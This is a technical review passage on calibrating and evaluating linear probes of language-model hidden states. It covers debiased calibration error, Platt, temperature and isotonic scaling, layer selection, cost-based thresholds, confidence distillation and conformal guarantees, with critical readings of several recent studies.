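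### Forty layers and one winner

Picking the layer with the lowest ECE adds a second bias. If 40 layers each had a perfectly calibrated probe with evenly spread outputs, and each probe were tested on its own 200 cases, the ECEs would average 0.09 with a standard deviation of about 0.017. The lowest would typically be about 0.05 and the highest about 0.13. Readers could easily mistake the peaks and dips in a plot of these values for real differences between layers, and reporting only the best layer would make it look better calibrated than the others when it isn't.

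In a real sweep, all layers share the same test cases and probes at neighbouring layers give similar outputs, so the range is narrower. But a sweep over layers, penalties and token positions can include far more than 40 candidates. The remedy is to choose a candidate on one set of cases and report its score on another. This applies to AUROC and log loss as well as ECE, because the best of many noisy scores is too good on average.

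### Corrected estimates, intervals and proper scores

One way to reduce the bias is to estimate the contribution of chance and subtract it. For squared calibration error, the debiased estimate is

Σ_k (n_k / n) × [ (o_k − e_k)² − o_k (1 − o_k) / (n_k − 1) ]

with o_k the share of positives in bin k and e_k the mean output, as before. The second term in the brackets estimates how far chance alone would move the share. Because it may exceed the first, the result can be slightly negative, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. A negative value simply means that the data show no sign of miscalibration.

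*T-Cal* (2022) gives an example in which the uncorrected estimate of calibration error is lower on average for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one. The miscalibrated model is underconfident, so its labels are more predictable than its outputs imply. The bins therefore contain less noise, which can lower the estimate by more than a small real error raises it. Subtracting the noise term removes this effect.

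The ordinary ECE has no equally simple correction. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the usual method, which replaces each bin's share of positives with random draws around it, measures how much this raises the ECE on average, and subtracts that increase from the original ECE. For a perfectly calibrated probe, this removes only about 40% of the bias, so the 0.09 in the example would become about 0.05. Roelofs and colleagues propose another estimator, which uses bins with equal numbers of cases and adds bins until the share of positives stops rising from bin to bin. In their simulations, it did better than a debiased estimate for miscalibrated models but worse for perfectly calibrated ones.

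These choices can change which recalibration method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on ten image classifiers. The standard ECE gave the same best method as their reference estimate for three classifiers, and their own estimator did so for seven.

A bootstrap interval, often the first remedy people try, estimates the variance of a measure but does not remove its bias. The method draws many new test sets from the existing one, with replacement, and uses the spread of the measure across them. For ECE, this adds to the bias, because each resampled set contains the original chance errors plus new ones. In the example of the calibrated probe, the resampled ECEs would centre on about 0.12, and the interval would almost never include the true value of 0. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead builds an interval around a debiased estimate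 of the squared error.

A simulation can test whether an observed ECE is larger than chance would produce. For each test case, it draws an artificial label that is positive with the probability the probe gave, and then it computes the ECE with these labels. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated probe with the same outputs and bins would have.

Proper scores avoid the problem. The Brier score and the log loss are plain averages over cases, so for a fixed probe they are unbiased at any sample size, and the bootstrap works well for them. They also make it easy to compare two layers on the same test cases. The standard error of the difference in average loss is the standard deviation of the per-case differences divided by √n. If the Brier scores of two layers differ by 0.005 on 1,000 cases, and the per-case differences have a standard deviation of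 0.1, the standard error is about 0.003, so the gap could well be noise.

### Three ways to refit the probabilities

All three standard methods need labelled cases outside the probe's training set. The probe has partly memorised its training cases and separates them better than new ones, so a slope fitted to the training cases would be far too steep.

Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset to the scores by minimizing log loss on these calibration cases. At the minimum, the average predicted probability equals the share of positives among them, and the remaining errors have no linear trend with the score. This corrects a wrong slope or offset, but systematic errors remain if the true relationship between score and probability isn't a sigmoid.

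If the scores separate the calibration cases perfectly, the best slope is infinite, just as in training. Platt's original version prevents this by moving the target labels away from 0 and 1. If there are N positive cases, their target is (N + 1) / (N + 2) instead of 1, and the negative cases get a similar adjustment.

Temperature scaling changes only the slope, so an output of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and no yes-or-no decision at that threshold changes. This is harmless if the threshold is right, but it means the method can do little to help a probe that puts nearly all cases on one side of the threshold.

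Isotonic regression sorts the calibration cases by score and starts with each label as its own block. Wherever a block has a higher average than the next one up, the method merges the two and gives both their joint average. Six cases with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, in order of score, get the probabilities 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The result is a step function that can approximate any rising curve. But the lowest and highest steps are often exactly 0 and 1, and a single new case on one of them with the opposite label makes the log loss infinite. Using the method with log loss therefore requires limiting the outputs to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

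The number of labels each method needs follows from how much it has to estimate. Suppose that a probe's correct scores are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86, and that the sigmoid is the right shape. Standard theory then gives these typical errors for Platt scaling:

| Calibration labels | Error in the slope (correct value 1) | Error in the offset | Average error in the probabilities |
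|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With 100 labels, then, Platt scaling is worthwhile for a probe with an ECE of 0.2 but may make a nearly calibrated one worse. Temperature scaling estimates only the slope, so its average error with 100 labels would be about 0.02 if the offset is already right. If the offset is off by much more than 0.26, fitting the offset too is worth the extra noise. Halving the error takes four times as many labels with Platt or temperature scaling, and about eight times as many with isotonic regression.

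### Why two numbers can be enough

Li and Sur identify conditions under which no other function of the score would do better than Platt scaling, even though nothing guarantees that the true curve is a sigmoid. The hidden states must follow a normal distribution, and the true probability of a positive label must follow a probit-type curve, meaning the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, possibly stretched or shifted. As the calibration set grows, Platt scaling then converges to the function of the score that is perfectly calibrated and closest to the true probabilities, whether closeness is measured by squared error, the divergence behind log loss, or any of a family of similar measures.

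Because this curve is so close to the sigmoid, the result carries over approximately to logistic labels. For balanced classes, in the notation used earlier for a learned weight vector ŵ at an angle θ to the true one, w*, the slope that Platt scaling approaches is

a = (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) × cos θ / √( 1 + (π/8) × ‖w*‖² × sin² θ )

For the earlier example, with lengths of 2 and 4 and an angle of 37 degrees, this gives 0.32, the multiplier that brought the outputs close to the true shares.

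Li and Sur describe the best calibrated classifier as a mixture of the probe's score with random noise. A larger angle between the probe's direction and the true one means more noise, which moves the probability towards chance. For a case whose score is one standard deviation above the average, with a true weight vector of length 2, the correct output is 0.88 if the probe's direction is perfect. It falls to 0.78 at 37 degrees, 0.66 at 60 degrees and 0.55 at 80 degrees. At a right angle the score contains no information, and every case gets the base rate. Two layers with different angles can both be perfectly calibrated after Platt scaling, but the layer with the larger angle will have outputs closer to the base rate and a worse Brier score.

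In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and 2,000 dimensions, Platt scaling on 100 labels left the classifier visibly miscalibrated, but a much larger calibration set corrected it. The fitted slope was 0.34 and the offset −0.15, close to the theoretical values of 0.30 and −0.16.

Li and Sur also trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings of photographs, newsgroup posts and molecules. They kept the real embeddings but generated the labels from a logistic model, so that they knew the true angle. The "angle method" in the table uses that angle to calibrate the scores.

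| Embeddings | ECE, raw | Angle method | Platt, 100 labels | Isotonic, 100 labels | Platt, 500 labels | Isotonic, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.139 | 0.025 | 0.093 | 0.111 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| Molecules | 0.139 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

Platt scaling beat isotonic regression in five of the six comparisons, but the artificial labels gave it an advantage. They were generated by a logistic model, so the sigmoid that Platt scaling fits had nearly the right shape. The angle method is not yet practical for hidden states because it needs an estimate of the angle, and the estimator that worked on simulated inputs was unstable on the real embeddings. Li and Sur therefore had to supply the true angle.

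### Results on trained probes

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recalibrated two probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Both read the hidden state of the last answer token at the middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B. One was linear, and the other was a neural network with two hidden layers. The table also includes two measures that don't require access to hidden states. They are calculated from repeated answers to the same question, and measure how often the model gives a particular answer and how much its answers vary (their entropy).

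| Signal | ECE, raw | ECE after Platt scaling | Brier score, raw | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Non-linear probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Answer frequency | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Answer entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |

Choosing between the two probes by ECE would favour the non-linear one, before or after recalibration, but the linear probe has the better Brier score both times. The linear probe's remaining ECE of 0.072 accounts for at least 0.005 of its Brier score, so its advantage in resolution is larger than the difference in Brier scores. Answer entropy shows that a raw ECE can be a poor measure of the information in a signal. High entropy means that the model is unsure, so Platt scaling probably had to reverse the sign. Answer entropy was the worst signal in the table before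 recalibration and had the second-best Brier score afterwards.

The low ECE values after Platt scaling call for some caution. Shi and colleagues fitted a correction to several datasets together, using confidence signals from other models. The pooled ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within single datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the pool. They conclude that a pooled ECE after Platt scaling mostly measures the fit, and that the ECE for a single dataset is closer to what a user with one kind of task will see. Probes trained on a mixture of datasets could have the same problem, although these within-dataset figures do not come from the probes.

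Koyun applied temperature scaling to all 288 combinations of image model, dataset and label budget in PRISM. In the best case, a probe with 18 classes and 1% of the training labels, the ECE fell from 0.465 to 0.020. In 49 combinations, it did not fall. These failures were concentrated in three datasets, including MHIST, where many probes put nearly every image in one class. That is largely an offset error, which a temperature cannot correct. Platt scaling might have helped, but Koyun did not test it. In some of the other failures, the ECE may already have been so low that only noise was left to remove.

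The best result used 682 labelled images to train the probe and 12,128 labelled validation images to fit the temperature. Someone with that many labels would use most of them for training. Koyun therefore repeated the analysis with validation sets cut to the same percentage as the training sets, and the corrected ECE at 1% of labels rose by only 0.009.

On Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals, this left 30 validation images per hospital at the smallest budget. The fitted temperature then hit the edge of its allowed range (0.1 to 10) in 47% of the combinations, but the ECE changed by no more than 0.001. This is probably because the probes separated most of these images almost perfectly, so any steep slope gave outputs near 0 and 1, nearly all of them correct. An unstable temperature could do more harm with a noisier label, or when measured by log loss.

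### Using several layers at once

A researcher doesn't have to settle on one layer. Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues (2022), in *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling*, extended temperature scaling to all the layers of image classifiers. They trained a linear probe after each block of a network, using the network's own training data. On held-out data they then fitted one non-negative weight per layer and added up the weighted scores. For a yes-or-no label, the equivalent formula is

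p = sigmoid( β₁ s₁ + β₂ s₂ + … + β_L s_L )

where s_k is the score of the probe at layer k. Setting every weight except the last to zero gives ordinary temperature scaling of the network's output. The method has fewer than 20 numbers to fit, so it needs little more held-out data than a single temperature. And because the weights combine different directions, it can change the ranking as well as the probabilities.

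On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the combination gave a standard network an ECE of 0.023, compared with 0.060 for temperature scaling. The log loss fell from 1.16 to 1.04 and accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.5%. The AUROC stayed at 0.991, although it improved on corrupted images. The gains tended to be larger when the network had less training data. But Khalifa and colleagues compared the method with the rescaled output of the final layer, not with the best single probe, so the results don't show how much a combination adds over a well-chosen layer.

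Later methods for language models, such as EAGLE and the probes of Kyriakou et al. and Salehmohamed et al., also combine layers. Some of these probes still had ECEs above 0.1, so combining layers does not remove the need for recalibration.

### A procedure for choosing a layer

The raw validation loss usually used to pick a layer combines two kinds of error. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) separate them by recalibrating the scores, much as Siegert does for the Brier score. The resulting drop in loss is the calibration error, and the remaining loss reflects how well the scores distinguish the classes. They applied this to deciding when to stop training a network and found that the two errors reach their minimum at different times, so the point with the lowest raw loss is best for neither. For logistic regression in many dimensions, they also prove that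 the two errors are lowest at different penalty strengths. They advise minimising the loss that remains after recalibration during training, then correcting the calibration error afterwards.

The same reasoning applies to layers and leads to this procedure:

1. Split the labelled cases into a training set, a calibration set and a test set, all from the source where the probe will be used. Keep cases from the same question or text together.
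2. At each layer, train probes with several penalty strengths on the training set.
3. Fit Platt scaling to the scores of every probe on the calibration set.
4. Compare the probes by their log loss or Brier score after this correction, and choose the lowest. If the gap between two layers is less than about two standard errors, treat them as tied.
5. Apply the chosen probe and its correction to the test set once. Report AUROC, the proper score and ECE, before and after recalibration, along with the number of cases and bins.

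Steps 3 and 4 can use the same cases. Fitting two numbers to n cases makes the log loss look too low by about 1/n, or 0.001 for 1,000 cases, and this error is nearly the same for every layer. With isotonic regression, the error is larger and varies more between layers, so the comparison needs separate cases or cross-validation. Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling, but Platt scaling is safer for a yes-or-no probe, which often has an offset error too.

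ECE is not suitable for step 4, because after Platt scaling it is near 0 even at a useless layer. The choice between log loss and Brier score matters less. Log loss is the better guide if confident errors are especially harmful, and the Brier score is less affected by wrong labels.

This example compares three hypothetical layers before and after recalibration, using figures from the idealised model with a true weight vector of length 2. The probes at layers A and B both point 37 degrees away from the true direction, but the weight vector at layer A is about three times too long. The probe at layer C is 53 degrees off, and its length is right for that direction.

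| Layer | AUROC | ECE, raw | Log loss, raw | Log loss after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.78 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.71 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Layer A has the worst raw log loss and ECE of the three layers, and its log loss is higher than the 0.69 of a probe that always outputs 0.5. After recalibration, it matches layer B. Platt scaling changes only the slope and offset of the existing scores and adds no information about individual cases, so the difference it removed cannot have been due to a lack of information at layer A.

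Removing the slope error makes the difference between layers A and C larger relative to the noise and reverses their raw order. When a gap remains, refitting with isotonic regression can test whether the shape of the curve is responsible. If the gap is still there, the weaker layer's scores contain less information about the label. The layer itself may contain more information than its scores do, since extra training labels could bring the probe closer to the true direction, and a non-linear probe might recover information that a weighted sum misses.

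## Using probe scores as confidence estimates

A probe that ranks answers well can be used to choose the 100 most suspicious ones to check, even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. But deciding whether a particular answer is worth the risk requires a probability that matches the observed frequency.

### What different uses require

If a team reviews a fixed number of cases, or flags a fixed share of them, only the order of the scores matters. Suppose the positive cases in the four-group example are correct answers from a language model. A team that reviews the 100 lowest-scoring answers finds 90 wrong ones whether the scores are calibrated, overconfident or underconfident, because all three sets of scores rank the groups in the same order.

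An alarm also needs a threshold. To keep false alarms at 1%, a researcher can score cases known to be harmless and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. This requires no positive examples, and the scores don't have to be probabilities. With 1,000 harmless cases, the true false-alarm rate will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%.

If positives become rarer and nothing else changes, the threshold keeps the same false-alarm rate, but a smaller share of alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and the probe catches 90% of positives, that share falls from 99% when half of all cases are positive to 48% when 1% are. If the scores of negative cases shift, the false-alarm rate changes, and the researcher has to set the threshold again.

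Calibration matters more when combining signals, because their overconfidence adds up. Suppose half of all cases are positive and two detectors with independent errors both output 0.9. Bayes' rule adds their log-odds, 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4, which gives a probability of 0.99. If each detector is overconfident and only 75% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are positive, the correct combined probability is 0.9, so the chance of a negative is 10% instead of 1%. Fitting a logistic regression to both raw scores on labelled cases can avoid this problem by correcting the slopes and offset, and it also accounts for overlap between the signals.

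Forecasts of repeated attempts can magnify errors too. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.1 probability of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, its probability of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is 0.81. If a probe outputs 0.05 instead of 0.1, the forecast is 0.56. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* tested such forecasts on MATH-500, using probes trained to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over many samples. For 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.154 for a forecast that used the result of one sampled answer, 0 or 1, as the probability. The probability that a particular answer is correct can be a poor estimate of the probability that a new attempt will succeed.

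The same kind of probe can help divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, another attempt after the first k adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of success. A second attempt adds 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.05 when p is 0.95. In the same study, allocating attempts by probe output solved more problems than giving every question the same number.

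### A cost example

Suppose a system can either answer a question or stay silent. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and silence earns nothing. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected gain from answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive when p is above 0.75. In the four-group example, answering all 100 questions in the top group earns 90 − 3 × 10 = 60 points. Answering the group with 60% correct loses 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 points, and the two lower groups lose even more.

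| Outputs for the four groups | Groups above 0.75 | Points | Thresholds that earn 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.9 (calibrated) | top group | 60 | between 0.6 and 0.9 |
| 0.01 / 0.2 / 0.8 / 0.99 (overconfident) | top two groups | 0 | between 0.8 and 0.99 |
| 0.4 / 0.48 / 0.52 / 0.6 (underconfident) | none | 0 | between 0.52 and 0.6 |

All three probes have the same AUROC, but only the calibrated one produces a net gain at the threshold of 0.75. For the overconfident probe, losses in the third group cancel the gains in the fourth. The underconfident probe's scores are never high enough to trigger an answer.

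The last column shows that a tuned threshold recovers the whole loss. A user with labelled cases can compute the points for several thresholds and keep the best, without changing the outputs. This needs a reasonable number of labels, because with only 25 from each group, the third group would look profitable by chance about 7% of the time.

However, a tuned threshold fits only one set of penalties. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead of 3, the break-even probability falls to 0.5 and the third group becomes worth answering. A user with calibrated outputs lowers the threshold to 0.5 and earns 100 points, while a user of the overconfident probe who keeps a threshold of 0.9 earns 80 until they retune it. If the penalty differs from question to question, recalibrating the outputs once is simpler than tuning a threshold for every penalty.

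### Thresholds and rankings in a monitoring study

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* used probes to monitor multi-step arithmetic for errors that the researchers had inserted into earlier steps. It chose the layer by AUROC and the thresholds using held-out scores.

The default threshold maximises the share of corrupted cases above it minus the share of clean cases above it. A second option is the 99th percentile of the clean scores. Both depend only on how the probe ranks the held-out cases, so a wrong slope or offset would not matter. A third option multiplies the default threshold by 0.7, and its effect depends on calibration. Lowering a threshold from 0.9 to 0.63 could add many alarms if the probe is underconfident, but hardly any if its outputs cluster near 0 and 1.

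One response to an alarm used the probe only for ranking. The model wrote several versions of the next step, and the system kept the one with the lowest probe output. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and did not change any correct answers to wrong ones. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

In all five model variants, the study's probes detected inserted errors with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But when the researchers used the same scores to predict which of the corrupted cases would end in a wrong answer, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53. This was the study's main problem, and better calibration would not have solved it. The cost rule requires the probability that the answer is wrong, which even a perfectly calibrated probability of an inserted error does not provide.

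### A separability figure that depends on calibration

Some researchers choose a layer by how well its probe ranks examples, then report that probe's probabilities. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the OLMo 2 language models' knowledge of facts in their public training data. They paired the correct answer to each four-option question with an incorrect one, and trained a logistic regression probe at every layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They picked the layer with the highest AUROC and reported its probe's average output for the correct answers in the test set.

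For questions about entities that appear only once in the training data, this average was 84% in the 7-billion-parameter model, while the model itself answered correctly only 54% of the time. The abstract calls the 84% "separability" and concludes that models encode rare facts that they fail to express.

A probe's average output on correct answers does not measure separability. In the four-group example, this average is 0.67 for the calibrated outputs, 0.73 for the overconfident ones and 0.54 for the underconfident ones, although the AUROC is the same for all three. A probe that outputs 0.84 for every answer would average 0.84 on correct answers without distinguishing them from incorrect ones.

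The two percentages also have different chance levels. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on a four-option question, while an uninformative but calibrated probe would output 50% for each answer in a balanced pair. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not directly comparable, so they compare each condition's rank on the two metrics. But these ranks still depend on calibration. For common entities in the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy was the highest of all conditions, at 92%, and the average probe output was the lowest, at 72%. A probe with less extreme outputs could produce that result without any loss of information.

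Another measurement by Ye and colleagues supports the conclusion without this weakness. They trained a classifier called SAPLMA to score all four options from the hidden states and counted how often the highest-scoring option was correct, which depends only on how the classifier ranks the options. For rare entities, that option was correct 76% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose own accuracy was 54%, and 79% of the time in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose own accuracy was 68%. The gap in the smaller model is therefore about 22 percentage points, not 30. Part of it may arise because they measured accuracy by averaging over 11 answers, ten of them sampled at random.

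### Training a model to state the probe's confidence

A probe needs access to hidden states, which users of a commercial model usually don't have. Xi and colleagues therefore used their probe to train a model to state its confidence alongside its answer. They sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question, replaced the stated confidence with the probe's output, and discarded responses whose wording contradicted the new number. They then trained the base version of the model, which had not been trained as an assistant, on 10,000 of these responses.

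The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. "Other datasets" is the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA.

| Source of the stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model with Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.294 | 0.715 |
| Trained on the share of correct samples | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
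| Trained on probe outputs | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on probe outputs averaged by question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |

The same training without the replaced numbers left the ECE on the other datasets at 0.522, so nearly all of the gain came from the probe's outputs. ConfTuner gets a similar gain without a probe by training the final confidence directly against correct and incorrect answers with a version of the Brier score. Its ECE on the other datasets was slightly higher than that of the model trained on probe outputs, but it ranked answers better. However, among responses that also gave a confidence during the reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on probe outputs.

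A model that imitates a probe can be expected to copy its errors of scale, and two hybrid experiments by Xi and colleagues partly test this. Labels based on the share of correct samples are more extreme than the probe's outputs and order the responses differently. The first experiment kept the order of those labels but used the probe's milder values. This lowered the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.096 to 0.047 but barely changed it on the other datasets (0.228 to 0.233). The second experiment kept the probe's order but used the labels' more extreme values. The ECE on the other datasets was 0.145, compared with 0.113 for the probe's own outputs.

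The scale of the labels therefore affects the student, but their order mattered more on unfamiliar data. A more direct test would be to train students on deliberately distorted versions of one probe's outputs.

A student also copies errors other than those of scale. Xi and colleagues trained another student on answer frequency, the share of samples that agree with a given answer. On the 13.4% of questions where the average probe output was far above this frequency, the frequency underestimated accuracy by 0.38, and the student underestimated it too. When the original model chose the same wrong answer on MMLU whatever the order of the options, the student trained on probe outputs remained confident, as the probe had.

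*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also uses a probe as a teacher, but leaves the language model's output unchanged. A linear regression reads the hidden state before the model answers and is trained to predict the output of a probe that reads the hidden state afterwards. A user can then estimate confidence without generating an answer, which would take more than twice as much computation.

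The best-layer post-answer probes had a lower ECE than the models' stated confidence, by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics. Their AUROC was higher by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07 respectively. Distillation preserved part of this advantage. On factual questions, the ECE was 0.161 for a pre-answer probe trained on correctness labels, 0.133 for the distilled student and 0.104 for the post-answer probe.

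In the study, students trained on 25 examples also beat pre-answer probes trained on 25 labels. But the teacher had learned from the full training set, so the students benefited indirectly from many more labels.

Because this student minimises squared error, it learns the teacher's average output among cases that look alike before the answer. Suppose the teacher is overconfident and outputs 0.01, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.99 for four equal groups of cases, and the pre-answer state distinguishes only the upper two groups from the lower two. The student will output about 0.9 for the upper half, where the true rate is 75%. If the state contains no information, the student will output 0.5 for every case, which matches the overall rate. Overconfidence can thus partly average out, but an offset error does not. If the teacher outputs 0.23, 0.64, 0.80 and 0.96, the student without information will output 0.66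 for every case, although only half of them are positive.

A teacher is also likely to give more extreme outputs on its own training cases than on new ones. In their MMLU experiment, Xi and colleagues avoided this by splitting the questions in two and labelling each half with a probe trained on the other.

### Whether output confidence does as well

An answer's token probabilities are available without a probe and may be just as informative. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probe scores with output confidence, the product of the token probabilities adjusted for response length, on 500 TriviaQA questions and seven language models. The probe ranked answers slightly better in the two smallest models. Output confidence did better in the other five, which had 410 million to 7 billion parameters, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76 compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for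 the probes.

The largest gap in the paper's results table is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, although the abstract gives it as 0.157. Either gap is large enough to matter. The comparison also favoured the probe by using the best of five token positions.

The results of Xi and colleagues suggest the opposite. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B, the average probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.636, while their probe reached 0.948. One likely reason is that Xi and colleagues trained on about 10,000 answers, while Roy and colleagues trained on about 400 at a time. Another is that a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final one. The token probabilities had an ECE of 0.251 at an accuracy of 0.729, which implies an average confidence of about 0.98. Probabilities that are nearly always close to 1 may differ too little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

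According to Roy and colleagues, the probe's advantage is that it works before the model has produced any output. At that point its AUROC was a modest 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B. Confidence in a complete response is not yet available, but the model has already computed the probability of its first token. Comparing the probe with that probability would show whether the probe is needed even at this stage.

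A probe may also rank cases well mainly because it uses the same information as the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict a model's loss on each next token. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the rank correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514, but it fell to 0.289 after controlling for the probability of the top token and the norm of the hidden state. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60% of the correlation on average. In some models, including Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, almost no correlation remained.

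On question-answering tasks, where a signal remained, Carmichael reports that a probe flagging 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the errors that confidence monitoring missed. If the 20% refers to the probe's own flags, random flagging would catch more of those errors, one in five on average, so the remaining correlation is better evidence of extra information than this catch rate is.

Anyone who already has output confidence can test what a probe adds by fitting one logistic regression on output confidence alone and another on output confidence and the probe score, then comparing their log loss on held-out cases. Adding the log-odds of the two signals by Bayes' rule would count much of the evidence twice. If two detectors contain the same information and both correctly output 0.9, the combined probability is still 0.9, but adding their log-odds would give about 0.99.

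### Guarantees without calibrated probabilities

Even if a probe's outputs are badly calibrated, conformal prediction can produce sets of labels that are guaranteed to contain the true label in at least, say, 90% of cases. For each held-out case, the procedure subtracts the probe's output for the true label from 1. It then sets a cut-off at the 90th percentile of these values, with a small correction for sample size. The set for a new case includes every label for which 1 minus the probe's output is no higher than the cut-off.

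The guarantee assumes that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The value for the new case's true label is then equally likely to take any rank among the held-out values, so it is at or below the cut-off at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the outputs do not match observed frequencies.

In the four-group example, with the 400 cases as held-out data, the lowest and highest groups get a single label and the two middle groups get both labels. The sets are identical for the calibrated, overconfident and underconfident outputs. With the offset error of 1, which gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.64, 0.80 and 0.96, only the highest group gets a single label. The guarantee still holds, but this miscalibration makes the sets less useful because only 100 cases get a single label instead of 200.

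The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. With a target of 70%, every group in the example gets a single label, and 75% of the labels are correct overall, but only 60% are correct in the middle groups. A user who has to weigh the consequences of one answer needs to know how often labels are correct in similar cases, which this guarantee does not provide.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, applied the idea to save computation. They trained linear probes on layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B to predict the model's final answer before it wrote its reasoning. If the probe's confidence was high enough, the system returned the predicted answer immediately. Over 27 datasets, this reduced the computation used to generate text by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

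Ashok and May describe the standard guarantee, but its proof does not cover the threshold they used, because they tuned it on validation data. They chose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the accepted validation predictions were correct. If a threshold accepted 100 validation cases and had a true accuracy of 88%, it would pass this test by luck about a third of the time. When the task was to predict whether the model would follow a required output format, as few as 84% of accepted predictions were correct.

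A stricter rule could support a guarantee for accepted predictions, even without calibrated probabilities. With a single threshold fixed in advance, 96 correct predictions out of 100 would be enough to reject an accuracy of 90% or lower at the 5% level. Trying several thresholds would require a correction for multiple testing.

Either approach also needs new cases that resemble the held-out ones. Ashok and May tested this on multiple-choice and sentiment datasets by training the probes and setting the thresholds only on other datasets for the same task. The average saving was 81%, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points. When training and test cases came from the same dataset, accuracy had risen slightly.
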